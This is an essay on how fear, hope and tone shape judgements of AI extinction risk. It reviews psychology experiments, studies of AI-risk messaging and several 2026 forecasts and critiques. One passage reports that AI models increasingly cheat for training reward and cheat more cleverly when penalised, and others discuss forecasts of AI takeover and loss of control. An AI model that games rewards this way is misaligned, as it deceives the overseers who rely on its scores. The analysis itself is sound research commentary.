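The replication covered only the kiss experiment. Rottenstreich and Hsee had also asked how much people would pay to avoid a brief, painful but harmless electric shock. The median was $7 for a 1% chance of the shock and $10 for a 99% chance. For the same chances of losing $20, the medians were $1 and $18. If people were paying only to avoid the shock, $7 to escape a 1% chance implies that it is as bad as losing $700, while $10 to escape a 99% chance implies that it is about as bad as losing $10. These answers are hard to reconcile, but people might reasonably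 also pay to avoid the wait, which is unpleasant even when the shock is unlikely. Because the kiss result failed to replicate, there is also reason for caution about the shock result until others have repeated that experiment with a large sample.

In *Probability Neglect* (2002), Cass Sunstein used such results to argue that when an outcome arouses intense emotion, people concentrate on how bad it would be and pay too little attention to how likely it is. Neglecting a probability differs from overestimating it. People in the shock experiment knew the odds because the researchers had told them. Someone who neglects probability might accept that the chance of extinction from AI is 0.1% and still demand the same policy as they would at 10%.

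That demand could also come from a careful calculation, because extinction would be an enormous loss. But a person who has done the calculation should want fewer precautions against a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction than against a one-in-ten risk, and should be able to say roughly at what probability their answer would change. If no change in the probability would alter their view, they are neglecting probability. The same test applies to someone so attached to an AI cure for ageing that they would accept any risk to get it.

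### What emotion can reveal

In *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions* (2018) and earlier work, the philosopher Sabine Roeser argues that much of this research is wrong to treat emotion as mere noise in a calculation that experts could do better without it. Her argument concerns whether a risk is acceptable, which depends on the expected number of deaths and also on whether people consented to the risk, whether those in danger are the ones who benefit, and whether they could have avoided it.

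Suppose skydiving and a factory's fumes each kill one person in a thousand. The skydivers know the odds and jump anyway, but the people living beside the factory never agreed to breathe its fumes. The two risks look the same in a table of death rates, but most people would be angrier about the factory. Roeser would say that their anger helps them notice a real moral difference. A regulator who dismissed the anger as irrational would overlook that difference.

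If Hubinger's estimate is right, a few AI companies are imposing a risk of death above 10% on eight billion people, nearly all of whom had no say. Coxon's accusation that the companies are "gambling with our lives" expresses anger at this lack of consent. The anger doesn't make the estimate any more likely to be correct. But even if the true figure were 2%, the wrong would be smaller and people would still not have agreed to the risk.

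One objection is that we can notice unfairness without feeling anything. An official could read the same facts about the factory and conclude calmly that the neighbours have a legitimate complaint. Roeser replies that somebody incapable of sympathy or indignation would not fully grasp what was wrong. This is much stronger, and harder to prove, than the claim that emotions draw attention to moral problems. But the weaker claim is enough to justify listening to angry or frightened people before deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

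Another objection is that emotions also respond to things that don't matter morally. People may fear strangers out of prejudice, or resent a machine because it seems uncanny. Roeser accepts that emotions can mislead and that people should examine them, partly by using other emotions. For example, sympathy for patients might temper someone's anger at a company developing a drug. This is sensible, but it means that an emotion can only begin a moral argument, because someone still has to identify what the emotion is responding to and explain why it matters.

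Slovic's later work gives another reason not to discard emotion. He found that large numbers of deaths often leave people unmoved, which he calls psychic numbing. A report of thousands of deaths may arouse hardly more concern than one person in danger. For the same reason, the public will often give far more to rescue one identified child than to prevent many more anonymous deaths.

Experiments from *The Risks We Dread* show a similar limit on fear. Different groups of people read that a disease, an accident or an earthquake would kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people in their town within a week, and rated how afraid they would be from 0 to 10. In all four experiments, people were significantly more afraid of a disaster that would kill 100 than of one that would kill 10. But they were not significantly more afraid of 1,000 deaths than of 100. For a disease, ratings were 1.4 points higher for 100 deaths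 than for 10, and about the same for 1,000 as for 100.

The proposed explanation is that people fear losing those they know, and most people have only about a hundred others in their social circles. Whatever the cause, fear that stops growing at 100 deaths is no stronger for human extinction than for a factory accident that kills a hundred people. If every life matters equally, extinction would be tens of millions of times worse than the accident, so judging by fear alone would badly underrate it.

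Roeser thinks emotions can reveal what calculations miss. Slovic's results on numbing show that the reverse can also be true, which is a good reason to use both. They also imply that someone who feels nothing about a forecast of billions of deaths isn't necessarily judging it more rationally than someone who is terrified.

### Why calm and hope can distort too

Most critics of emotional talk about AI worry about fear, but the same experiments suggest that pleasant feelings can also distort judgements of risk. In Johnson and Tversky's experiment, the happy story had as large an effect as the sad one. In Finucane's, favourable information about a technology's benefits led people to judge its risks as lower. Someone who lowers their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe because a product launch put them in a good mood makes the same kind of mistake as someone who raises it because a disaster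 film frightened them.

Calm can mislead people in a different way. If people use their feelings as a guide to danger, they may take an absence of fear as a sign that they are safe. But dread depends on vivid images, and a superintelligence is hard to picture because nobody has seen one. Many people may therefore feel no fear of one, however dangerous it would be.

Experiments on mood usually can't show whether fear makes estimates of risk less accurate, because they use calm people for comparison, and calm people's estimates may also be wrong. If frightened participants estimate a risk at 8% and calm ones at 4%, the experiment shows that mood affected the answers, but the true risk could be 8% or higher. Researchers would need an independent measure of the risk to tell which group was closer.

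Independent evidence suggests that people are too optimistic about themselves. In 1984 the psychologist Neil Weinstein reported that people tend to think they are less likely than others to suffer various misfortunes. Many of them must be wrong, because most people cannot have a below-average risk when everyone's risk is roughly similar. FORRT's *Why it won't happen to me* lists one replication, which found the same tendency but weaker effects.

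Nobody can hope that human extinction will happen only to other people, but a similar optimism might affect AI companies. Each could believe that its own models are less likely than its rivals' to cause a disaster, and therefore that it should be the one to build superintelligence, but they can't all be right. Weinstein's participants were thinking about their own lives, though, so his results don't measure what executives believe. They also don't show that hope causes the optimism, because people may know more about their own precautions than about other people's.

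### What would count as distortion

To show that emotion distorts people's estimates of probability, an experiment must give everyone the same evidence and change only how they feel. Few of these experiments do that. Johnson and Tversky came closest, because their sad story contained no information about most of the risks people had to estimate. In the nuclear power experiment, different groups read descriptions containing different facts, and the imagination experiment changed what people were thinking about. The survey of fear and anger compared people who may have had very different lives.

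The experimenter also has to check that the feeling changed and that it caused the new answer. One way to do this is to remind some participants where their mood came from. If people who have just watched a sad film give higher estimates of risk, but those reminded of the film do not, the first group was probably mistaking its sadness for a sign of danger.

A study of whether emotion distorts judgements of risk has to measure likelihood and importance separately. The question "How worried are you about AI?" combines the two. A better experiment would ask people for the probability of a defined outcome by a fixed date, then ask separately how much they would give up to prevent it. If a frightened group gave the same probability as a calm group but wanted stricter laws, its forecast would be no worse. Whether the frightened group gave the danger too much weight, or the calm group too little,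 would be a moral question.

Emotion can distort an estimate and, by chance, make it more accurate. Suppose the true chance of a flood is 3%, and a man who believes it is 1% raises his estimate to 3% after hearing sad news about a friend. His new estimate is correct, but he has no better reason for it than he had for the old one, and he'll probably lower it again when he cheers up. Removing emotion from a forecast therefore won't necessarily improve it.

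The classic experiments also used ordinary hazards such as fires, gas and disease. Some researchers have since tested messages about AI, but mainly on the general public.

Almost all the participants in the studies of emotion and risk were laypeople, many of them students or paid online volunteers. They usually answered within minutes, about subjects they had no special reason to study. A professional forecaster may spend weeks on a question, break it into parts, discuss it with colleagues and later learn the result. Working this way could reduce the effect of a passing mood. Efendic and his colleagues cite research linking the inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit to how readily people stop and reflect, so the effect may vary with a person's style of thinking.

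Expertise does not guarantee protection, however. The forecasters who judged a detailed story about Poland more likely than a simpler one were professionals. AI researchers might also be exposed to stronger emotions than anyone in these experiments, since they may spend years among worried or excited colleagues, with their careers and savings at stake. A twenty-minute experiment can't measure how years of such exposure affect their estimates.

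We also can't tell from these experiments how much of the disagreement about AI comes from emotion. In the Rosenberg study, the concerned group's initial median was 250 times the sceptics'. If fear had doubled every estimate in the concerned group, removing its effect would still leave their median 125 times as high. Fear might have a much larger effect on people who think about extinction every day, or it might have none. We can't work out which from a change of a point or two on a ten-point scale of "riskiness".

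## What do frightening and hopeful messages about AI do to the people who hear them?

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change attitudes or behaviour by describing a threat. Coxon's thread was a fear appeal because it warned of death and raised the possibility of a ban. Andreessen's claim that slowing AI down will cause deaths is also one. Only a few experiments have tested messages about AI, but psychologists have studied fear appeals on other subjects since at least the early 1950s.

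### Fear persuades, a little

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples from 127 articles, with more than 27,000 people. The experiments took place between 1962 and 2014, according to the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015). Fear appeals raised scores on a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received a fear appeal would score higher than about 61% of the comparison group.

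The messages worked better when they described the harm as severe and the audience as personally at risk. They were also better at promoting a single action, such as getting vaccinated, than a lasting habit, such as exercise. The data did not support some psychologists' expectation that very frightening messages would do worse than moderately frightening ones.

In this research, an "effective" message is one that moved people towards what it recommended, whether or not they understood the risk any better. A message that exaggerated a danger tenfold would count as effective if more people followed its advice. Only 71 of the 248 studies measured whether anyone felt afraid, so in most of them the facts in the message, rather than fear, could have persuaded people.

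*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute over even this modest conclusion, in which opponents argue that fear appeals provoke defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases. Opinions are also easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, where a fear appeal made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

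### When there is nothing to do

Kim Witte, a communication researcher, proposed a model in 1992 to explain why some fear appeals fail. In *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, Witte (1995) describes how people who hear a warning first judge how serious the threat is and whether it could affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they stop paying attention. In 1988, for example, American authorities urged 80 million households to test for radon, a gas that causes lung cancer. The tests were cheap and simple, but few people felt threatened enough to respond.

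If the threat does seem serious, people ask whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out. If they believe both, they try to control the danger. Otherwise, they try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or deciding that the speaker is manipulating them. A more frightening message produces more action until the threat begins to outweigh people's confidence in the response, at what Witte calls the critical point. Beyond that point, it produces more avoidance.

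Witte suggests that hazards people both dread and know little about, such as nuclear accidents, combine high threat with low confidence. Extinction by a superintelligence would be another such hazard. An ordinary reader of Hubinger's post can't align a superintelligence, and Hubinger wrote that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for doing so either. Under Witte's model, many readers would turn away or accuse him of manipulation. Some people did call the post fear marketing, but people who aren't frightened at all can also suspect that of a company about to sell shares.

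The meta-analysis supports only part of the model. Fear appeals worked better when they told people what they could do, but those that didn't still did not backfire. This finding may be less reassuring for messages about AI. Witte notes that people who receive no advice fall back on what they already believe about coping with the danger. People frightened about cancer already know they can see a doctor, but nobody has experience of coping with a superintelligence.

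The model also fits political dangers awkwardly. Witte treats angry protest by people who live near a nuclear reactor as a way of controlling fear. But when only governments and companies can reduce a risk, protest may be an ordinary person's most practical way to control the danger.

Reassurance can fail for a similar reason. After the Chernobyl accident, European authorities told the public that their own reactors were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear power stations, only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect them if one happened, and another 43% wanted to know about preventing accidents and the effects of radiation. This suggests that neither a risk estimate like "more than 10%" nor a reassurance like "don't worry" tells people what they most want to know, though the poll doesn't show that the reassurance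 made anyone more afraid.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out other worries?

Critics of catastrophic predictions about AI have long argued that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, such as spreading misinformation and reproducing bias. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in total between February and June 2024.

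Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in style. A test of emotional framing would keep the subject the same and vary how it was written.

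The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The question asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" the harm, so participants may have thought extinction more probable or only more possible. Hoes and Gilardi therefore measured likelihood and impact separately in the later experiments. The extinction headlines changed ratings of present harms, on ten-point scales, as follows:

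| Rating of present harms | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood within ten years | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur | −0.42 | +0.11 |

None of these changes was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, although the fall of 0.42 came very close. If that fall was real, people who had read about extinction thought present harms mattered less. The larger third experiment did not reproduce the fall. Its reported P-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a large distraction effect is unlikely. The article's title still makes a stronger claim than its text, where the researchers say they "do not find consistent evidence" of distraction.

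The result applies to individual readers, who can worry about two things at once. It may not apply to newspapers and parliaments, which have limited space and time for competing issues. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not show whether extinction narratives affect funding, regulation and the agendas of institutions. Critics also claim that these narratives attract investment to AI and so make present harms worse. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT increased both the investment and the worry, but neither side has tested its explanation.

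Some campaigners complain instead that talk of extinction moves people too little. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Existential risk mobilised people least in every demographic group, while jobs and children mobilised them most. The researchers, who want more public pressure for AI regulation, partly blame people's tendency to avoid reminders of death. They cite terror management theory, but Tannenbaum and her colleagues tested three of that theory's predictions about fear appeals that mention death and found support for none. People might also respond less to extinction because they think it unlikely.

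Trippenbach and his colleagues recommend telling vivid stories of present harm, such as a young person's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, "regardless of how common they may be". They acknowledge that such stories can make people think these deaths are more common than they are. A campaign that followed this advice could therefore distort the public's judgement of risk even if every story were true.

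Their paper appeared ten months before Coxon's posts. Lichtenberg reports that within about 48 hours of those posts, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had proposed an international treaty. These reactions show that a warning of extinction can get a response from people outside the field, though a few politicians are not a mass movement.

### An evening at Harvard

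The Harvard event in March 2026 tested a longer message. Nate Soares argued for about 13 minutes that superintelligence threatens everyone, then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and 13 minutes answering questions. The two men wrote up the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

The median estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. That sounds like a large shift, but participants chose from ranges, and the median moved only from "40–60%" to "60–80%". The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and the other 54 kept it the same. The change depended on how much people said they already knew about the arguments:

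| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers may have learned the most because the arguments were new to them, or they may have been less able to spot the weak ones. They also gained the most confidence, 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs and felt they understood the subject better. But people usually feel more confident after hearing a persuasive speaker, whether or not the speaker is right. The result for experts is based on only two people.

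The survey had no control group, and the comparison leaves out about half of the roughly 180 people who attended. Some respondents may have raised their answers because they knew what Soares thought. Since the survey didn't ask how anyone felt, it can't show whether the audience responded to his arguments, his manner or the alarming conclusion.

### Stories from possible futures

A personal story can make a risk seem closer without changing what people think should be done about it. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that helps people write about their own lives as though some event had happened. It writes an opening from details such as the person's job and family, then suggests words as the person continues the story.

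In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the event was a 14-month wait for a medical specialist after cuts to training grants. In another, with 894, it was a cyberattack on satellites. The researchers compared these stories with an expert's story on the same subject and with using the system to write about something unrelated. The effects, in standard deviations, were:

| Outcome | Against the expert's story | Against unrelated writing |
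|---|---|---|
| Science funding: how close the risk felt | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding: support for policy | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellites: how close the risk felt | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellites: support for policy | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The risk felt closer to participants in both experiments, by almost the same amount, but support for policy rose clearly only in the experiment about satellites. People who knew little about the subject tended to change their views more, as they did at Harvard.

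Neither experiment concerned the risks of AI. If the method worked for AI, a writer could use it to tell a moving story about a woman who loses her job to AI or one whose cancer AI cures. In both cases the writer would start by assuming the event had happened, so the feeling of closeness would not be evidence of how likely it was.

The closest available test of tone comes from climate research. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents the same two scenarios for 2050, one with strong climate action and one without. Some parents read them in a neutral report, and others in an AI-written letter that appeared to come from either a stranger living in 2050 or their own child as an adult.

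The letters increased empathy with people living in 2050 by about half a point on a seven-point scale. They had no clear effect on fear, hope, guilt, motivation to act, support for climate policy, or how many parents donated a 50-cent bonus to charity. Parents who read the letter from their child felt slightly less relaxed. Both letters also made the good future seem less likely, by 0.42 points for the stranger's letter and 0.30 for the child's, although the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

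The last result is a reason for caution when writing hopeful accounts of AI. These parents liked the good future more but believed in it less, even though vivid details can make a story more believable. They may have doubted it because they also read about the bad future, or because the letters seemed artificial.

This trial does not prove that tone is harmless. The letters included details of daily life that the report did not. The emotion questions were about climate change in general, and many parents had probably had feelings about it for years. The main analysis excluded nearly a third of the eligible participants because they hadn't read both scenarios. That left 659 readers of the report but only 515 and 480 readers of the letters, so those who finished the letters may have differed from those who finished the report.

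A limited search for experiments from 2025 and 2026 found none that varied the tone of a message about AI risk while keeping its content fixed. *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) is fairly close to the subject. It used favourable and unfavourable news articles about robots that work beside people in factories, though such robots are very different from a superintelligence. Readers rated the favourable articles more positively, particularly in emotional terms, which confirms that they noticed the framing.

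### Contagion and cascades

After the September posts, several critics said that warnings of extinction were harmful in themselves. In *The contagion of fear*, the engineer Cantrill (2026) confesses to a prank from his first year at university. He and some friends ran into a room full of students writing term papers and shouted that a computer virus was spreading. People screamed, pulled out cables and lost their work. When the pranksters admitted there was no virus, some of the students didn't believe them.

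Cantrill thinks Coxon has spread fear in much the same way, but calls him "more vector than index case", meaning that Coxon caught the fear from others and passed it on. Cantrill argues that experts should be especially careful when they raise an alarm, because the public has to trust them and fear spreads faster than the evidence.

The prank shows that a false alarm can do damage and that a correction may not undo it. But Cantrill knew there was no virus, while Coxon appears to believe what he wrote. If a virus had been spreading, the same shout might have saved people's work. The comparison therefore works only if Coxon is wrong, which Cantrill tries to show separately by arguing that people control what AI can do in the physical world.

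Cantrill's wording is also more frightening than Hubinger's. He tells parents of newborns that, by this estimate, their child has a more than 10% chance of dying before middle school. This restates the figure fairly, but he also attributes it to Coxon, who gave no probability.

Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, calls the warnings "ridiculous and irresponsible" and accuses AI leaders of projecting their anxiety onto everyone else. He writes that "everyone needs to relax a bit". His reasons include the difficulty of making bioweapons and the number of people needed to launch a nuclear missile. But if he is wrong, his advice could also do harm by persuading people to ignore a danger they might have helped prevent. Neither he nor Cantrill offers data on how the posts affected readers.

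Kuran and Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which repeating a claim makes it seem more plausible, describes more precisely how such a fear might spread. Lichtenberg adds the related idea of an information cascade, in which people copy those who have already spoken instead of relying on their own judgement. Copying can be rational for each person, but later endorsements then add little evidence.

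Suppose a reader gives AI catastrophe a 1% chance, which is odds of 1 to 99, and then hears five researchers say they are worried. If each has independent evidence that is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, the reader should double the odds five times, to 32 to 99, or about 24%. If four of the researchers are repeating the fifth, the reader should double the odds only once, which gives about 2%. A reader who mistakes the repetition for independent evidence will greatly overestimate the risk.

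Cantrill similarly worries that the number of frightened experts "becomes its own kind of evidence". This worry is sensible in Coxon's case, because Hubinger and Marks worked at the same company and had probably discussed the same arguments. But they may also have seen different experiments, and nobody has measured how independent their judgements are. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter in July asking the American government to support tools for pacing AI development, so concern about AI development did not begin with Coxon's thread.

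A cascade may explain the reaction to Coxon, but this is still conjecture. View counts measure how often the posts appeared on screens, not how many people came to believe them. Lichtenberg also points to the backlash against data centres, which most Americans by then opposed having nearby. To establish a cascade, researchers would need to show that people became more worried because others were worried, and not because of the arguments or their existing distrust of the industry. Reassurance can also cascade, if people dismiss the danger mainly because everyone around them does.

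### Apocalyptic talk and violence

The most serious charge against alarming language is that it leads to violence. Abrams (2026) argues in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* that people who expect the end of the world may come to think extreme acts are justified. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. The suspect had earlier told podcast journalists that AI "would likely lead to the end of the human race". Abrams also cites the Zizians, a small group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat, and Theodore Kaczynski, who bombed people for nearly 20 years hoping to destroy industrial society.

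These cases show that some violent people justify themselves with apocalyptic beliefs, but not how often such beliefs lead to violence, because Abrams chose cases in which violence had occurred. She also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times, and almost none of those people attack anyone. Kaczynski's campaign ended decades before AI executives began talking about extinction.

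Even so, a very rare effect could matter. If a warning led one reader in ten million to violence, an audience of 100 million would include ten attackers. None of the experiments described here could detect an effect that small, so Abrams's claim is plausible but untested.

She says that AI leaders must be open about the risks but should avoid "doomerism", which is harder than it sounds. Her examples of apocalyptic rhetoric include Altman's mild remark that if AI goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong". Someone willing to kill to prevent extinction might be as alarmed by a calm statement that its probability is 10% as by an emotional one. But speakers can avoid describing their opponents as murderers, and that applies equally to Andreessen, who called preventing a life-saving AI "a form of murder".

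### What silence does

Leaving out a sincere warning can also mislead people. If a doctor thinks a lump has a 10% chance of being cancer and tells the patient there is nothing to worry about, the patient will be calmer but will know less. Hubinger would likewise have misled the public if he had called the danger negligible while believing it was above 10%.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price replies to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and dismissed such accounts as fearmongering. Price asks why people shouldn't care about both present and future risks, and argues that the editorial overlooked basic points about managing risk. Hoes and Gilardi's results give him some support, since their participants did not clearly lose interest in present harms after a warning about extinction.

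Silence can also bias what the public hears about expert opinion, even if nobody lies. If half of 100 researchers put the risk at 1% and half at 20%, the average is 10.5%. If 40 of the worried researchers say nothing for fear of causing panic, the average among those who speak is about 4%. If instead 40 of the unworried ones say nothing, perhaps because calm opinions attract little attention, it is about 17%. Coxon's claim that senior colleagues soften their words for the press would, if true, be an example of the first bias.

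This argument supports stating a sincere estimate, but it doesn't show that the estimate is right or justify every way of expressing it. Hubinger could have given the same figure without the exclamation mark after "kill all humans". No experiment has tested whether that would have changed how readers judged the risk.

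## Does an emotional tone show that the analysis is unsound?

A frightened tone does not by itself show that an analysis is faulty, because people can be frightened by a danger they have correctly identified. Readers who can't check a forecast about AI often judge it by how the forecaster sounds, and someone who writes that he is scared and angry may seem less reliable than someone who writes neutrally. This suspicion has some basis, since experiments have found that a passing mood can shift laypeople's estimates of unrelated risks.

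### When tone counts as evidence

Tone is evidence of error only if it is more common among unsound analyses than among sound ones. Suppose a reader has 100 analyses of some danger, 40 of them unsound. An alarmed tone appears in 24 of the unsound analyses and 18 of the sound ones. An alarmed analysis then has a 24 in 42 chance of being unsound, or 57%, compared with 40% for one picked at random. The strength of this evidence is the likelihood ratio:

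P(alarmed | unsound) / P(alarmed | sound) = 60% / 30% = 2

The odds that an analysis is unsound start at 40 to 60, and doubling them gives 80 to 60, which is again a probability of 57%. Even in this case tone is a poor filter, because a reader who rejected every alarmed analysis would lose 18 sound ones and keep 16 unsound ones.

If the danger is real, it will frighten competent analysts too. An engineer who finds deep cracks in an occupied tower will probably sound alarmed, and the alarm is no reason to doubt the cracks. If 36 of the 60 sound analyses were alarmed, the ratio would be 1, and the reader could not use tone to judge whether an analysis was sound.

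The ratio therefore depends on how likely the danger is to be serious, which is usually what people are arguing about. Let d be the reader's probability that a sound analysis would find a serious danger. Suppose sound analysts are alarmed 70% of the time when the danger is serious and 10% of the time when it isn't, while unsound analysts are alarmed 40% of the time either way. The ratio is

0.4 / (0.7d + 0.1(1 − d))

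For a reader who thought at first that the analysis was equally likely to be sound or unsound, this gives:

| Reader's d | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an alarmed analysis is unsound |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.1 | 75% |
| 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.6 | 38% |

Someone who is nearly sure that AI is harmless has good reason to distrust alarmed analysts, but can't use their alarm to persuade anyone who isn't already nearly sure. People who distrust calm analysts have the same problem. In this example, a reader with a d of 90% should give a calm analysis about a 63% chance of being unsound. All these rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for AI.

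Tone also matters less once a reader can examine the analysis. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez calls METR's November report on Anthropic possibly the scariest AI report she has ever seen, but she also explains its main caveats, including its wide range and Anthropic's redactions. The Indian Express used a neutral tone but lost the caveats in its heading "No bottlenecks".

### The alarmed forecasts of November 2026

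In the weeks after METR's report, Kokotajlo, Christiano and Cotra all made alarming statements that relied on it. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes the evidence behind Kokotajlo's "scared, sad, and angry" post. Kokotajlo had thought there was only about a 4% chance that progress would accelerate as it did. His team calculated that, if METR was right, the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

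His colleague Lifland's median date for an AI that could take over AI research moved from about 2030 to 2027. The team also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. A forecaster who sees something happen that he gave a 4% chance should probably change his forecast, whether or not it upsets him.

The misleading part of Kokotajlo's post was the claim that an intelligence explosion "will be happening in 2027", rather than the emotional words "scared, sad, and angry". In a podcast later that month, he gave a more modest estimate, saying that full automation of AI research was "slightly more likely than not" in 2027 and might come in 2028 or 2029 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). When Patel introduced him as someone who thought AI was likely to kill everyone within a few years, Kokotajlo corrected him, saying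 that people would probably lose control unless AI companies slowed down substantially.

Kokotajlo's forecasts have also moved both earlier and later. He said in 2025 that the subject sometimes gave him nightmares, yet by January 2026 he had moved his dates later, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. This is some evidence that fear alone doesn't drive his estimates, although fear could still affect how far he moves them.

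Christiano was much more restrained. In the first of his lectures, published by Christiano and Wiblin, he said there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. He added that he had no quantitative model or reference class for such an event, so any number would only be someone's opinion. He supported his concern with evidence that AI models increasingly cheat to get the high scores that training rewards. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

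In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Zvi (2026) reports that Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers did not slow down, and the risk of losing control in that year at closer to 10% than 1%. Christiano cited METR's report and the performance of AI systems on research tasks in mathematics and computer science as recent reasons for expecting faster progress.

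Christiano's estimate of the danger from rushed development seems to have changed very little. In an earlier online discussion, he gave a 50% chance of takeover with no policy effort to prevent it, and 22% with realistic efforts. His "coin flip" in the lectures roughly matches the first figure. Zvi similarly remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano could have described much the same future in 2016. Christiano has become more alarmed mainly because he thinks that future is closer.

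Christiano also told his audience that most of them were more likely to die from an AI accident than from anything else. Heart disease causes about one in five deaths in the United States, so his claim implies that a typical American listener has more than a 20% chance of dying because of AI. This is far more extreme than anything in Kokotajlo's post, but Christiano said it in the same even tone as the rest of the lecture.

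Cotra's most frightening statement was conditional. If AI research entered a feedback loop in which each system helped build a better one, she expected the resulting systems to be able to overpower civilisation "very easily". thezvi quotes her view that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, the point at which AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic had said in August that it did not believe its models had reached that threshold. According to Mother Jones, Cotra also agreed with critics that the debate needed much more and better evidence.

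These forecasts are not independent. Cotra works at METR and is married to Christiano, and METR's report was the biggest single influence on Kokotajlo's team. If METR has overestimated the acceleration, all three have less reason for alarm, though Christiano would still have the mathematics results and the evidence of cheating.

### What the critics answered

Naam disputes the forecasts while describing the people behind them as competent and honest. He estimates that AI systems complete 80% of real tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take about 20 months if ability at real tasks doubled every four months. Naam's data would then delay the alarming forecasts by less than two years. His stronger argument is that ability at real tasks is growing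 much more slowly than the four-month doubling assumes.

He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR attributes about 80% of it to AI. The difference matters because an acceleration that depends on spending should fade when spending stops growing, while one that comes from AI could reinforce itself.

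Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed with Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast about the likelihood of what he called a software-only singularity, in which AI systems keep making AI research far more efficient without more computer chips or real-world data. Erdil gave it a 10% to 20% chance within three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%. They agreed that this was not a huge difference and that civilisation needed a plan in either case. Someone who ignored Kokotajlo because of his tone and listened to Erdil instead would still hear that AI might surpass every human expert before 2029.

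Zvi took a position between them. He put the chance of an AI that could take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting, but he thought many were catching up after ignoring months of earlier evidence. If he is right, a sudden burst of alarm may be a late correction rather than panic. Someone worried about AI can also reject an early date for its arrival. For example, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 about a 6% chance of coming true.

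### Marcus on Coxon

A critic can reject part of a statement without rejecting all of it, as Gary Marcus does in his response to Coxon. In a passage quoted by Talking Points Memo, he disagrees with Coxon about timing and accuses him of exaggerating what AI is likely to do soon. But he also calls Coxon's thread a "disconcerting (and plausible) firsthand perspective" on dangerous thinking at two leading AI companies.

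Marcus was calling Coxon's description of the companies plausible, not extinction by 2030. A former employee can accurately describe how his colleagues think even if he is a poor forecaster. Someone who dismissed the thread as hysterical would disregard that description along with the forecast.

Talking Points Memo compares extinction probabilities to a late-night argument in a student dormitory. This is partly a complaint about tone, and it has the same weakness as other arguments from tone. The article also argues, as Marcus does, that most AI researchers who predict extinction know very little about the fields the disaster would involve. A biologist could check a researcher's account of an engineered pandemic and point out its errors.

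### Who benefits from which tone?

People often explain away a forecast by pointing to the forecaster's interests. Michael Serazio, who studies media and culture at Boston College, does this with the extinction warnings in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). Much like Bender and Hanna, he argues that such warnings make the technology seem powerful enough to be worth investing in. He accepts that the risks may still be real, but thinks a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", whether or not the speaker intends it.

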